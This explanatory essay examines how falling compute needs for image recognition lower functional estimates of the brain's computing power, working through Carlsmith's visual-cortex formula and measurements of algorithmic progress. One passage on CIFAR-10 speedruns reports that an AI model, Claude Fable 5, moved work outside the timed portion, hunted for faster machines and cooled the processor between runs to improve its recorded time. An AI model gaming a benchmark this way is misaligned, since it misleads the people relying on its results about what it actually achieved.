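# How algorithmic progress lowers functional estimates of the brain's computing power

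## What a functional estimate is and which of its inputs depend on software

A functional estimate of the brain's computing power is a number of operations per second that a researcher reaches by way of a machine. The researcher picks a machine that does roughly what some part of the brain does, counts the machine's operations, and scales the count up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an estimate of this kind in 1988, starting from the cost of simple robot-vision routines. A more recent one comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long study for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It begins with a program that recognises objects in photographs and arrives at figures between 1e13 and 3e17 operations per second for the brain as a whole. (1e13 is a 1 followed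 by thirteen zeros; 3e17 is three times 1e17.)

A functional estimate depends on the program as much as on the brain. Programmers keep finding ways to do the same job with fewer operations, and the estimate for the brain can fall when a more efficient program replaces the old one in the calculation.

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. FLOPs are a count of operations, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. Computer vision papers often count a multiplication and an addition together, called a multiply-accumulate, as a single FLOP, so their figures may be half of a strict count. This factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties here, but it explains some disagreements between sources.

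### Why anyone estimates the brain's FLOP/s

People use functional estimates mostly for forecasting. If we knew how many FLOP/s it takes to do what a brain does, we could use the trend in computer hardware to predict when a machine that powerful will become available. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both published forecasts of this kind. The standard objection is that the machine would also need the right software, which might be very hard to write. Both men knew this and offered separate arguments about software.

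Open Philanthropy wanted the number for a less direct purpose, as one input to an estimate by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra of when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system. In machine learning, a training process uses data and computation to produce software that no one would otherwise know how to make. Training a system involves running it a great many times, so the computation needed to run it affects the computation needed to train it.

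Other researchers have since used the result. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s in estimating what the hardest tasks need at run time. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which seeks a unit for counting possible artificial minds, uses the same figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) instead uses 1e16, gives the range in the literature as 1e15 to 1e17, and says the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer".

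### Two ways to get a figure

The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. Carlsmith takes about 1e11 neurons, joined by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), and assumes that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives 1e13 to 1e15 signals arriving at synapses every second. He allows 1 FLOP per signal at the low end and 100 at the high end, to account for complications such as learning, so the total runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Computing whether each neuron fires gives the same range, using models that need between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Disputes about this method are about biology, specifically which details of a cell's behaviour a model has to include. A better image-recognition program would not change any of these inputs.

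The functional method estimates the brain's computing power from a task it performs rather than from its cells. The engineer Eric Drexler observed in 2019 that Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu, transcribes speech about as well as people do using about 1e9 FLOP/s. He supposed that the same task occupies more than 0.1% of the brain, and dividing 1e9 by 0.1% gives about 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Kurzweil had made a similar estimate in 2005 from a program that locates sounds. He also assumed 0.1% of the brain, but the program needed 1e11 calculations per second, so his estimate was 1e14. Carlsmith lists both estimates without endorsing either. They need not agree, since the tasks differ, but the hundredfold gap between them comes entirely from how much computation the programs use. Other functional estimates start from the retina, including some that use networks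 built to imitate its neurons.

Carlsmith trusted the mechanistic method more. He relied mainly on it for his often-quoted conclusion that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and used the visual-cortex estimate as a check.

### The 2020 visual-cortex estimate, step by step

"Compute" is shorthand for computing power. Training compute is the total used to produce a trained network, and inference compute is the amount the trained network uses on one input, such as one photograph. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 FLOPs to classify an image and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. A functional estimate uses inference compute because it compares the trained network with an adult brain at work, leaving aside how either acquired the skill.

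The estimate compares the network with the brain using a test called ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the usual form of the test, the network has to choose among 1,000 categories for each photograph. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which its first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its first five. The evidence for the human score is thin, because the top-5 figure of 94.9% comes from one person who labelled 1,500 images for a 2014 paper by Russakovsky and colleagues.

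The estimate can be written as one formula:

**E = C × r × k / f**

- **E** is the estimate for the whole brain, in FLOP/s.
- **C** is the inference compute per input, here the FLOPs the network spends on one image.
- **r** is the number of inputs per second that a person can handle.
- **k**, the human-level factor, is how many times more compute the network would need to match people fully at the task.
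- **f**, the brain fraction, is the share of the whole brain's capacity that goes into the task.

Multiplying C, r and k gives the FLOP/s that a machine would need to do the job as well and as fast as a person. Dividing the result by f to cover the whole brain assumes that the rest of the brain takes as many FLOP/s to match, per unit of capacity, as the part already estimated.

For some tasks that assumption would be absurd. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes many neural signals, but a computer does it in a single FLOP, so an estimate scaled up from mental arithmetic would put the brain's computing power far too low. Carlsmith defends using vision because brains evolved for tasks like spotting food and predators, which makes it a fairer test of what they can do.

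Carlsmith chose EfficientNet-B2 for C. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) tried to get as much accuracy as possible from each FLOP. They ran an automated search that scored candidate network designs on both accuracy and FLOPs, which produced a small network, B0. They then enlarged B0 in steps, increasing the number of layers, the width of each layer and the image resolution in fixed proportions. B2 is two steps up from B0. It reaches 80.1% top-1 and 94.9% top-5 accuracy at 1.0 billion FLOPs per image, and its top-5 accuracy matches the human labeller's to one decimal place. Carlsmith rounds the top-5 accuracy to 95% and the compute to 1e9 FLOPs per image.

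For r he used ten images a second, a figure on which the vision scientist Won Mok Shim told him there was fair consensus. This is how fast people recognise what is in a picture; they take much longer to pick the correct ImageNet label. Ten images a second at 1e9 FLOPs each is 1e10 FLOP/s. A single V100, a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020, could in theory perform ten thousand times as many operations per second.

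The next two inputs have to be estimated. A network that matches the human score on ImageNet still falls short of human vision, because it takes in coarser images, recognizes fewer categories and does worse on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith allowed for this by setting k at 10, 100 or 1,000.

He reached f in two stages. He first estimated what share of the brain's neurons are in the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, and in V1, its first area. A 1995 estimate gives V1 about 3e8 neurons, but newer counts in chimpanzees suggest the true number could be ten times higher, so he used 3e8 to 3e9. He found no good count for the whole visual cortex and put it at 1e9 to 1e10. Since the brain has 1e11 neurons, V1 has 0.3% to 3% of them and the visual cortex has 1% to 10%. He then estimated the share of that tissue's capacity that goes into anything like classifying images, for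 which he took 10% of the visual cortex, 1% of the visual cortex, and 1% of V1 alone.

In the middle case, running the network at ten images a second takes 1e10 FLOP/s, and multiplying by a k of 100 gives 1e12. One per cent of the visual cortex is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain is 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than that part. Scaling up by this factor gives an E of 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

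| Case | C × r (FLOP/s) | k | Tissue assumed to do the task | f | E (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1e10 | 10 | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1–1% | 1e13–1e14 |
| Middle | 1e10 | 100 | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01–0.1% | 1e15–1e16 |
| High | 1e10 | 1,000 | 1% of V1 | 0.003–0.03% | 3e16–3e17 |

The top of the high case is about 30,000 times the bottom of the low case. The choice of k accounts for a factor of 100, and the choice of f for the remaining factor of about 300. C and r don't contribute because each has the same value in every row. The range was never meant to cover the possibility that someone would build a more efficient network.

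### Which inputs change with software

C depends entirely on the software available at the time. Tan and Le list their networks next to older ones of similar accuracy. Inception-v4 has a top-5 accuracy of 95.0%, about the same as EfficientNet-B2, and uses 13 billion FLOPs per image. ResNet-152 uses 11 billion and is slightly less accurate, at 93.8%. If Carlsmith had picked Inception-v4, his low case would have been 1.3e14 to 1.3e15 FLOP/s, thirteen times higher, with the same photographs, human score and neuron counts.

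The informal post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* makes the same comparison between image recognition and the visual cortex. It acknowledges that the method cannot show whether other algorithms could do the work with much less computation.

The value of r comes from observing people, and no program affects it.

The brain fraction f comes from neuroscience and a good deal of judgement. Better neuron counts would improve the estimate, as would deciding whether neurons are the right thing to count. Measured by volume, energy use or synapses, the visual cortex might be a larger part of the brain, which would lower E. Defining the fraction is harder than measuring it, because no patch of cortex only classifies images. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith suggests thinking of f, loosely, as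 the share of neural firing or of signalling energy that the task drives.

Carlsmith does have some reason to think that the share is not tiny. Networks trained to classify photographs are among the best available predictors of how neurons in the visual cortex respond. In recordings from monkeys by Cadena and colleagues in 2019, what the animal was looking at explained an average of about 28% of the variation in firing in roughly half of the V1 neurons. A model that used such a network could account for about half of that explainable part. Multiplying half of the neurons by 28% and then by a half gives 7%. Using 7% of V1 instead of 1% lowers the high case to roughly 5e15 to 5e16 FLOP/s. But the share of variation that a model predicts may not be the same as a share of "capacity", and Carlsmith did not rely on the calculation. He worried that the question might be a bad one, like asking "what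 fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" It feels as though the answer must be at least a millionth, but it isn't clear that any number would be right.

The value of f depends on the task, not on the network that performs it. If a new network does the same task with fewer FLOPs, C falls and f should stay the same, so E falls too.

The remaining input, k, depends partly on software and partly on judgement, and it can cancel the effect of a fall in C. In the low case, k is 10 because the eye sends the brain several times more values than the network takes in. That ratio doesn't depend on the network's efficiency, so a fall in C lowers the low estimate by the same factor. In the middle case, k is 100, which is roughly the compute used by BiT-L, a bigger network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs, divided by the compute used by EfficientNet-B2. Multiplying that ratio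 by C cancels out EfficientNet-B2's compute and leaves BiT-L's. So if someone halves the compute needed for a 95% score without making robust vision more efficient, C halves, k doubles, and the middle estimate stays the same until robust vision needs less compute too. The high case adds another factor of ten, which is a guess, for further improvements. Anyone who wants to put a newer network into the formula therefore has to decide whether the old k still applies.

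### How much weight the numbers carry

Carlsmith puts very little weight on his functional estimates. He calls his values for k and f "very made-up" and says he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air" when describing the factor of 1,000, which he adds is not an upper limit. In the shorter version, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he says again that he holds the visual-cortex estimates "very lightly". Both texts rank functional estimates below mechanistic ones.

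Carlsmith used these estimates as weak evidence that his mechanistic range, which tops out at 1e17 FLOP/s, is not much too low. Pushing the visual-cortex estimate well above 1e17 would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 at ten images a second uses only about a thousandth of the FLOP/s of a model that would itself cover just 1% of V1, and he considered such values extreme. This is a sensible use of such uncertain numbers. It gives some reason to doubt very high figures, but it doesn't show how far below 1e13 FLOP/s the true requirement might lie.

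All of these reservations concern k and f. Carlsmith could take C from a published network rather than make it up, but C is the input that engineers try to reduce. They can do so without learning anything about neurons, and if k and f stay the same, the estimate for the brain falls by the same proportion. The estimate can therefore fall while the brain does not change, which raises the question of what it measures.

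## Measuring the fall in training compute at a fixed ImageNet accuracy

To measure how fast software improves, a researcher has to hold its performance constant. For image recognition, this means fixing the accuracy and finding out how much compute each new network needs to reach it. A paper on a new network usually reports a higher accuracy, but the network often used more compute too, so readers can't tell from the accuracy alone how much of the gain came from better design.

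Most of the careful work on algorithmic progress in vision measures training compute. A functional estimate uses inference compute, so these results cannot simply replace C in the formula. They are still the most thorough record of that progress, and anyone who measures a fall in inference compute must also choose a target and a starting point.

### AlexNet's accuracy as a finish line

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made the best-known measurement, at the AI company OpenAI. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network whose ImageNet result set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The version they trained reaches 79.1% top-5 accuracy. (The original paper reported 83.0%.)

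They compared AlexNet with fifteen later networks, mostly by training openly available versions from scratch with the suggested settings. Training proceeds in epochs, each a full pass through the 1.28 million training photographs. For each network they noted how many epochs it took to catch up with AlexNet, and then multiplied:

**training compute = FLOPs per image × images per epoch × epochs needed**

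AlexNet uses 0.77 billion FLOPs per image and took 90 epochs, which comes to 8.9e16. That covers only the forward pass, in which the network computes its answer. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network and costs about twice as much, so the full total is three times higher, about 2.7e17. EfficientNet-b0, the small network from which Tan and Le built their larger ones, uses 0.39 billion FLOPs per image and took 4 epochs. Its total is 6.0e15, or 44 times less. (The paper's appendix labels these totals as teraflop/s-days, but the numbers only work out if the unit is 1e15 operations. The slip makes no difference to the ratio.)

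A 44-fold fall is about five and a half halvings. Over the seven years from 2012 to 2019, that is one halving every 15 or 16 months, and Hernandez and Brown give 16. They estimate that hardware became 11 times more efficient under Moore's law over the same period.

Newer networks did not always need less compute. VGG-11, from 2014, took more than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, and ResNet-50, from 2015, took less than half as much. The 44-fold figure follows the record holders, the networks that needed the least compute of any up to their date:

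| Network | Year | Epochs needed | FLOPs per image (billions) | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOPs per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
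| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The split matters because only FLOPs per image has a counterpart in a functional estimate of the brain's computing power. GoogLeNet cut training compute by a factor of 4.3 but used 2.6 times as many FLOPs per image as AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, in the last row, uses half as many FLOPs per image as AlexNet, but this would also be a poor guide to the inference compute saved at equal accuracy, because a fully trained EfficientNet-b0 is far more accurate.

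Hernandez and Brown credit the gains to five ideas. The first is sparsity, or leaving out many of the possible connections between layers, which GoogLeNet's designers named as their inspiration. The second is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. Its inventors reported that it cut the compute needed to match an earlier network by a factor of 14. The third is residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer. The fourth is automated architecture search, which produced EfficientNet, a network that needed 1.8 times less compute than the best ShuffleNet. The fifth is choosing the right network size for the target accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 in depth, width and image resolution, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute.

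This attribution is fairly uncertain. They did not test each idea separately, and they relied a good deal on the inventors' claims, though they noted that inventors have an incentive to stress novelty. They did try to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, but could not get it to learn.

### How much the 44-fold figure depends on choices

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs of training and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the remaining 28. Later networks reached AlexNet's final accuracy early in training, when they were still improving rapidly. If AlexNet's designers had stopped at epoch 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the halving time about 17 months.

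The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network, had a larger effect. The usual practice was to cut it tenfold every 30 epochs, and on that schedule many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate smoothly for every network they trained except AlexNet. This often improved the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. ResNet-50 needed 8 epochs on the smooth schedule, and 31 epochs would have taken nearly four times as much compute. The choice of schedule can therefore shift the result by as much as a few years of progress.

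The overall gain is also sensitive to the last result in the series, the one for EfficientNet-b0. EfficientNet's developers supplied that figure from a run with one epoch of warm-up, a phase of smaller steps early in training, instead of the usual five. The run needed only four epochs in all, so one more would have lowered the overall gain from 44-fold to about 35-fold.

For a higher target, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy, Hernandez and Brown report that training compute fell 10-fold over four years, with a halving time of 17 months. These two figures are inconsistent. A 10-fold fall in four years means halving about every 14 months, while a 17-month halving time implies a 7-fold fall. The 7-fold figure looks right, because training ResNet-50 for 90 epochs at 3.86 billion FLOPs per image takes seven times as much compute as training EfficientNet-b1 for the 71 epochs it needed, at the 0.70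 billion FLOPs per image that Tan and Le list. Either way, the rate is close to the one at AlexNet's level. Hernandez and Brown had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the target, and they were surprised by how little it changed.

Hernandez and Brown count the final training run but not the architecture search that came before it, which makes EfficientNet look more efficient than it was. Other choices make the measured gain smaller. They did no tuning to speed up early learning, did not count efficiency gains from low-precision arithmetic, and used a version of AlexNet that probably started from better initial values than the original. They believe the net result is an underestimate, mainly because no earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy. Scaling up the methods of 2011 to reach it might have taken an enormous amount of compute, and the 44-fold figure leaves out AlexNet's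 improvement over that hypothetical system. This last omission doesn't matter for a functional estimate, since nobody can make one until some machine performs the task.

### Fitting one equation to many networks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation to published results at many levels of accuracy, rather than retraining networks to reach a single target accuracy.

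Erdil and Besiroglu built on a collection of 124 computer vision models tested on ImageNet, taking at most three from any paper. They left out re-implementations, whose reported results they considered unreliable, and networks found by automated architecture search, including the EfficientNets. Few papers state how much compute a training run used, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the architecture, the number of images and the number of epochs, or from the hours the processors ran, often assuming that the processors worked at 30% of their peak speed.

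Their equation gives top-1 accuracy, P, as a product of two terms, one for "effective compute" (X here) and one for "effective data" (Y):

**P = σ(X) × σ(Y)**

**X = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)**

**Y = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)**

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The equation measures compute in multiples of AlexNet's training run and data in multiples of its 1.28 million photographs, so for AlexNet both logarithms are zero. X is then 0.889 and Y is 1.783, which gives a predicted accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, compared with AlexNet's actual top-1 accuracy of about 63%. Because the terms are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy, however much there is of the other.

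The halving time comes from the second line. Each year adds 0.159 to X, so a researcher can keep X constant while reducing ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, per year. This divides compute by 2.8 every year, which halves it about every eight months. To estimate the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many resampled versions of their data. The average halving time was nine months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months.

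That interval allows very different falls in compute over seven years. A halving every 25 months gives a 10-fold fall, every nine months about 650-fold, and every four months about two million-fold. The equation also assumes that progress was steady. Erdil and Besiroglu chose it because their data, concentrated in the later years, were too limited for a more detailed one, and they warn that it is not evidence of a constant pace. The yearly gain in the use of data, 0.019, was too small to distinguish from zero.

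They used the same equation to estimate how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to the rise in accuracy. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the year (which stands for algorithms), the compute and the data are changed from AlexNet's values to those of a later network. They therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to average over every possible order. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, better algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and more compute for 35%. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, the larger network that Carlsmith used in setting k, algorithms account for 25%, compute for 50% and data for the rest. Algorithms were thus roughly as important as compute over the whole period, but mattered more in the early years.

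### Nine months or sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu object to measuring progress at a single accuracy. If the target is easy, an old network can reach it with a modest amount of extra compute, and newer designs seem to have saved little. If the target is hard, an old network might never reach it at any price, and almost all of the progress seems to be algorithmic. They illustrate this by calculating the halving time for different targets from their own model:

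| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

They conclude that the choice of target can change the rate by a factor of ten, and suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because their target, AlexNet's accuracy, was low.

The table supports the general point better than it supports this explanation. At 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, the model gives a halving time of 7.7 months, which is still half of Hernandez and Brown's figure. Raising the accuracy to 84% shortens the halving time by less than a third. Nearly all of the tenfold variation comes from the row for 88%, which probably reflects a ceiling in the equation. Accuracy can never exceed σ(Y), which is 86% for a network trained on the standard photographs in 2012. Near the ceiling, the required compute approaches infinity,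 so a tiny rise in the ceiling looks like a very large reduction in compute.

Their other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown's modern re-implementation of AlexNet benefited from improvements in the software that runs networks on graphics processors, such as Nvidia's cuDNN library. Faster software shortens running time but does not reduce the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted. Better software could instead distort the nine-month figure. Where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred compute from processor hours at an assumed 30% of peak speed, any later rise in real utilisation would make recent networks appear to have used less compute than they did.

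A simpler explanation is that the two papers measured different things. Hernandez and Brown tracked the least compute needed to reach one modest accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated an average trend across published networks, each at the scale its designers chose. Some designs help only at large scale. The researcher Andrej Karpathy found that a miniature vision transformer, a newer kind of network, did poorly when he limited it to the compute of a small network from 1989. A test at AlexNet's accuracy misses many gains of this kind, which a trend across large published networks includes.

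The two results don't contradict each other, since 16 months lies well inside the interval from 4 to 25 months. But a functional estimate requires the rate at its own target accuracy. Carlsmith's target is 95% top-5 accuracy, which is higher than both levels Hernandez and Brown tried, so neither 9 nor 16 months is a measurement of the rate at that target.

### Speed records up to 2026

Compute at fixed accuracy has kept falling since 2022, but recent work uses other targets and often measures training time in seconds instead of counting FLOPs. The longest series of results is for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The series grew out of DAWNBench, a Stanford competition. Howard (2018) explained in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* that DAWNBench rewarded the fastest and cheapest training to 93% accuracy on ImageNet and 94% on CIFAR-10.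 Hernandez and Brown report that entrants cut the cost of reaching the ImageNet target from $2,323 to $12.60. This 184-fold fall reflects newer chips, fuller use of them and lower cloud prices as well as better algorithms.

Jordan (2024) kept the 94% target in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*. Karpathy had reported the same score for a human on CIFAR-10 in 2011. The previous record, set by a programmer known as tysam-code, was 6.3 seconds on one A100, an Nvidia graphics processor. David Page had set an earlier record on a V100, and Jordan converted that time to A100 seconds for comparison. Jordan later posted a faster version in *cifar10-airbench*. The AI company Hiverge then beat that version's time, and in 2026 the research group Fulcrum described how Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had beaten Hiverge's in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*.

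| Record for 94% on CIFAR-10 | Date | Seconds on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| David Page | 2019 | 10.4 (converted) |
| tysam-code | 2023 | 6.3 |
| Jordan | April 2024 | 3.29 |
| Jordan, later version | after April 2024 | 2.59 |
| Hiverge | by 2026 | 1.98 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 1.83 |

From 2019 to 2026 the time fell by a factor of 5.7, halving roughly every 33 months, about half the speed of Hernandez and Brown's trend. Relatively few people compete for this record, and the easy savings on a fixed target run out, so the slower pace may not mean that algorithmic progress in vision has slowed by half. Time is also an imperfect proxy for FLOPs. Jordan's last step in 2024 was to compile the program, which cut the time by 14%, from 3.83 to 3.29 seconds, but left the number of operations unchanged at 3.6e14.

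The FLOP figures that Jordan does give again depend heavily on the accuracy target. In the 2024 paper, 94% accuracy took 3.6e14 FLOPs, 95% took 1.4e15 and 96% took 7.2e15, so each extra percentage point multiplied the compute by four or five. The later versions need 2.9e14 for 94% and 3.1e15 for 96%. Jordan therefore cut compute on the same photographs by a fifth at the lower target and by more than half at the higher one, as Erdil and Besiroglu would expect.

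AI systems now do some of this work, with modest gains so far. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents edit Jordan's program for the 96% target and run their own experiments. After 97 trials, the agents had reduced the training time by 4.6%, from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds. Claude Fable 5 improved on the Hiverge record by 7.6%, mainly by training on shrunken images first and full-size images later, an idea already common in ImageNet contests. Fulcrum had to remeasure the result because the model had also moved some preparatory work outside the timed portion, searched for faster machines and let the processor cool for a minute before each run. Such changes are less likely to distort a count of operations than a measured time.

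Recent ImageNet studies mostly keep the network fixed and look for ways to train it with less compute. *Recursive Block-Diagonal Coupling for Resource-Efficient Training of Vision Models* (2026) reports training DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, to 81.9% top-1 accuracy with 37.7% fewer FLOPs than ordinary training, which reached 81.8%. Training time fell by only 21.8%, partly because the program ran its networks one after another, although they could have run in parallel.

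The AlgoPerf contest isolates the training algorithm even more strictly by fixing the network, hardware and target for each of several tasks. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that the winning entry, Distributed Shampoo, trained a vision transformer to the ImageNet target in 43% of the allotted time, compared with 91% for a well-tuned standard method. Across eight tasks, its average advantage was about 28%. Neither method reliably trained ResNet-50 to its ImageNet target, and only one entry in the contest did.

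*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which required one group of settings to work for nine tasks. None of the 13 entries reached the ResNet-50 target, and four reached the vision transformer target. An updated version of Schedule-Free AdamW, the previous winner under these rules, came first. The organisers changed the hardware and the time limits, so its times do not measure how much training algorithms improved between the rounds.

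The 2026 results include a direct test of how the choice of target affects the comparison. At the full target for the vision transformer, a standard method called NAdamW was the fastest, using 75% of the allotted time, while one version of Schedule-Free AdamW used 88%. When Kasimbeg and colleagues eased the targets by 10%, Schedule-Free AdamW needed 27% and NAdamW 51%. The choice of target can therefore change which algorithm is more efficient, as well as by how much. Across all nine tasks, easing the targets moved one entry from twelfth place to second.

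These savings in training compute don't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run a trained network. DeiT-Base, for example, is the same size however someone trains it. Hernandez and Brown found, from a few examples, that inference compute fell at a similar rate to training compute, but the two can also move in opposite directions. Jordan's 2024 program runs the trained network on six shifted and mirrored copies of each test image and averages the answers, whereas earlier record holders used two copies. The extra copies allow training to stop after 10.8 epochs instead of 12.0, but they triple the FLOPs needed to classify each image, which are the FLOPs included in C.

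## Measuring the fall in inference compute, which the estimate uses

Training compute fell 44-fold, but mostly because training got shorter, which does not reduce C, the compute needed to run a trained network on one image. Dividing Carlsmith's 1e9 FLOPs per image by 44 would therefore overstate the fall in C.

Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at inference. Five years after AlexNet, a ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with 18 times less compute per image, which they report as a halving every 15 months. EfficientNet-B0 matched ResNet-50 after three and a half years with 10 times less compute, a halving every 13 months.

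The network that needs the least compute for inference may not be the one that needs the least for training. AlexNet's 0.77 billion operations per image divided by 18 is about 0.04 billion, so this ShuffleNet must have been much smaller than the 0.14-billion version that once held the paper's record for least training compute. A small network may only just reach AlexNet's accuracy at the end of a long training run. A larger one passes it early, so it needs less compute for training but more for every image afterwards.

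Each of these rates comes from a single pair of networks. Tan and Le's comparison of Inception-v4 with EfficientNet-B2 supplies another pair, at Carlsmith's target of about 95% top-5 accuracy. Inference compute fell 13-fold in the 39 months from February 2016 to May 2019, halving every 10 or 11 months. At a slightly lower accuracy of 94.4%, it fell from 5.7 billion operations for Inception-v3 to 0.70 billion for EfficientNet-B1, halving every 14 months. So all the pairs that end in 2017 or 2019 give roughly one halving a year.

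### What a published FLOP count leaves out

Extending this record past 2019 requires comparing figures from many papers, which don't all count operations the same way. The most common source of error is that a multiply-accumulate is two FLOPs, but some papers count it as one. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, gathered figures on inference compute for ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2021. They doubled the counts in vision papers to match the chip makers' convention, so EfficientNet-B1, which Tan and Le list at 0.70 billion FLOPs, appears in their data at 1.40 billion.

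EfficientNet-B2's 1.0 billion is likewise about 2e9 FLOPs on a strict count, so Carlsmith's C and every whole-brain figure he derived from it should be twice as large. His comparison with hardware also changes if the V100's rated speed follows the chip makers' convention. The processor could then do five thousand times the work of EfficientNet-B2 at ten images a second, not ten thousand.

Inconsistent unit labels can even reverse a ranking. The survey *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) lists 569 million "FLOPs" for MobileNetV1, a network for phones, and 300 million "multiply-add operations" for its successor, MobileNetV2. Both figures count multiply-adds, so MobileNetV2 needs about half as much compute. But a reader who took the labels literally would double the second figure to convert it to FLOPs, and conclude that MobileNetV2 needs slightly more.

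Operation counts for the same model can differ even when they use the same unit. Hernandez and Brown's software counted 2.0 billion multiply-accumulates for GoogLeNet, whereas Desislavov and colleagues' figure comes to 1.5 billion.

Published compute figures also cover one pass through the network, even when the published accuracy took several. AlexNet's designers averaged the network's answers on ten overlapping crops of each test photograph, so their reported accuracy took ten times the compute of one pass. Desislavov and colleagues therefore accept only accuracies measured with a single crop.

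Image resolution matters too, because the compute a convolutional network uses grows with the square of the image's width. Going from 224 pixels to 260 adds 35%. Some researchers test the same network at several resolutions, so pairing its best accuracy with its lowest compute gives a combination that the network never achieved.

Extra training photographs raise accuracy without increasing the compute used per pass. So does distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a larger one. A functional estimate can reasonably use a network trained in either way, since C includes only the compute used to run the trained network. But comparing a distilled network from 2025 with an undistilled one from 2019 mixes the effects of better architecture and better training.

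### The cheapest networks at about 80% accuracy

Many recent papers report only top-1 accuracy. In Tan and Le's table, every network with 80.0% or 80.1% top-1 accuracy has a top-5 accuracy between 94.9% and 95.1%, so 80% top-1 is a fair substitute for Carlsmith's target of 95% top-5.

Most of the later figures come from two papers. *MobileNetV4* (Qin, Leichner and colleagues, 2024) presents Google's latest networks for phones and compares them with rivals, including EfficientViT, which mixes convolution with attention (the central operation in transformers). *LSNet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of small networks whose basic operation processes a wide area of the image with little compute and then combines details from a narrow one. The compute figures below are in multiply-accumulates, so a strict FLOP count would be twice as high.

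| Network | Date | Multiply-accumulates per image (billions) | Top-1 accuracy | Image width (pixels) | Extra data or distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | December 2015 | 11 | 77.8% | 224 | None |
| Inception-v4 | February 2016 | 13 | 80.0% | 299 | None |
| EfficientNet-B1 | May 2019 | 0.70 | 79.1% | 240 | None |
| EfficientNet-B2 | May 2019 | 1.0 | 80.1% | 260 | None |
| NoisyStudent-B1 | 2019 | 0.70 | 81.5% | 240 | Extra photographs |
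| EfficientViT-B1 | 2023 | 0.5 | 79.4% | 224 | None |
| MobileNetV4-Conv-M | April 2024 | 1.0 | 79.9% | 256 | None |
| MobileNetV4-Conv-M, distilled | April 2024 | 1.0 | 82.7% | 256 | Both |
| LSNet-S, distilled | March 2025 | 0.5 | 79.0% | 224 | Distillation |
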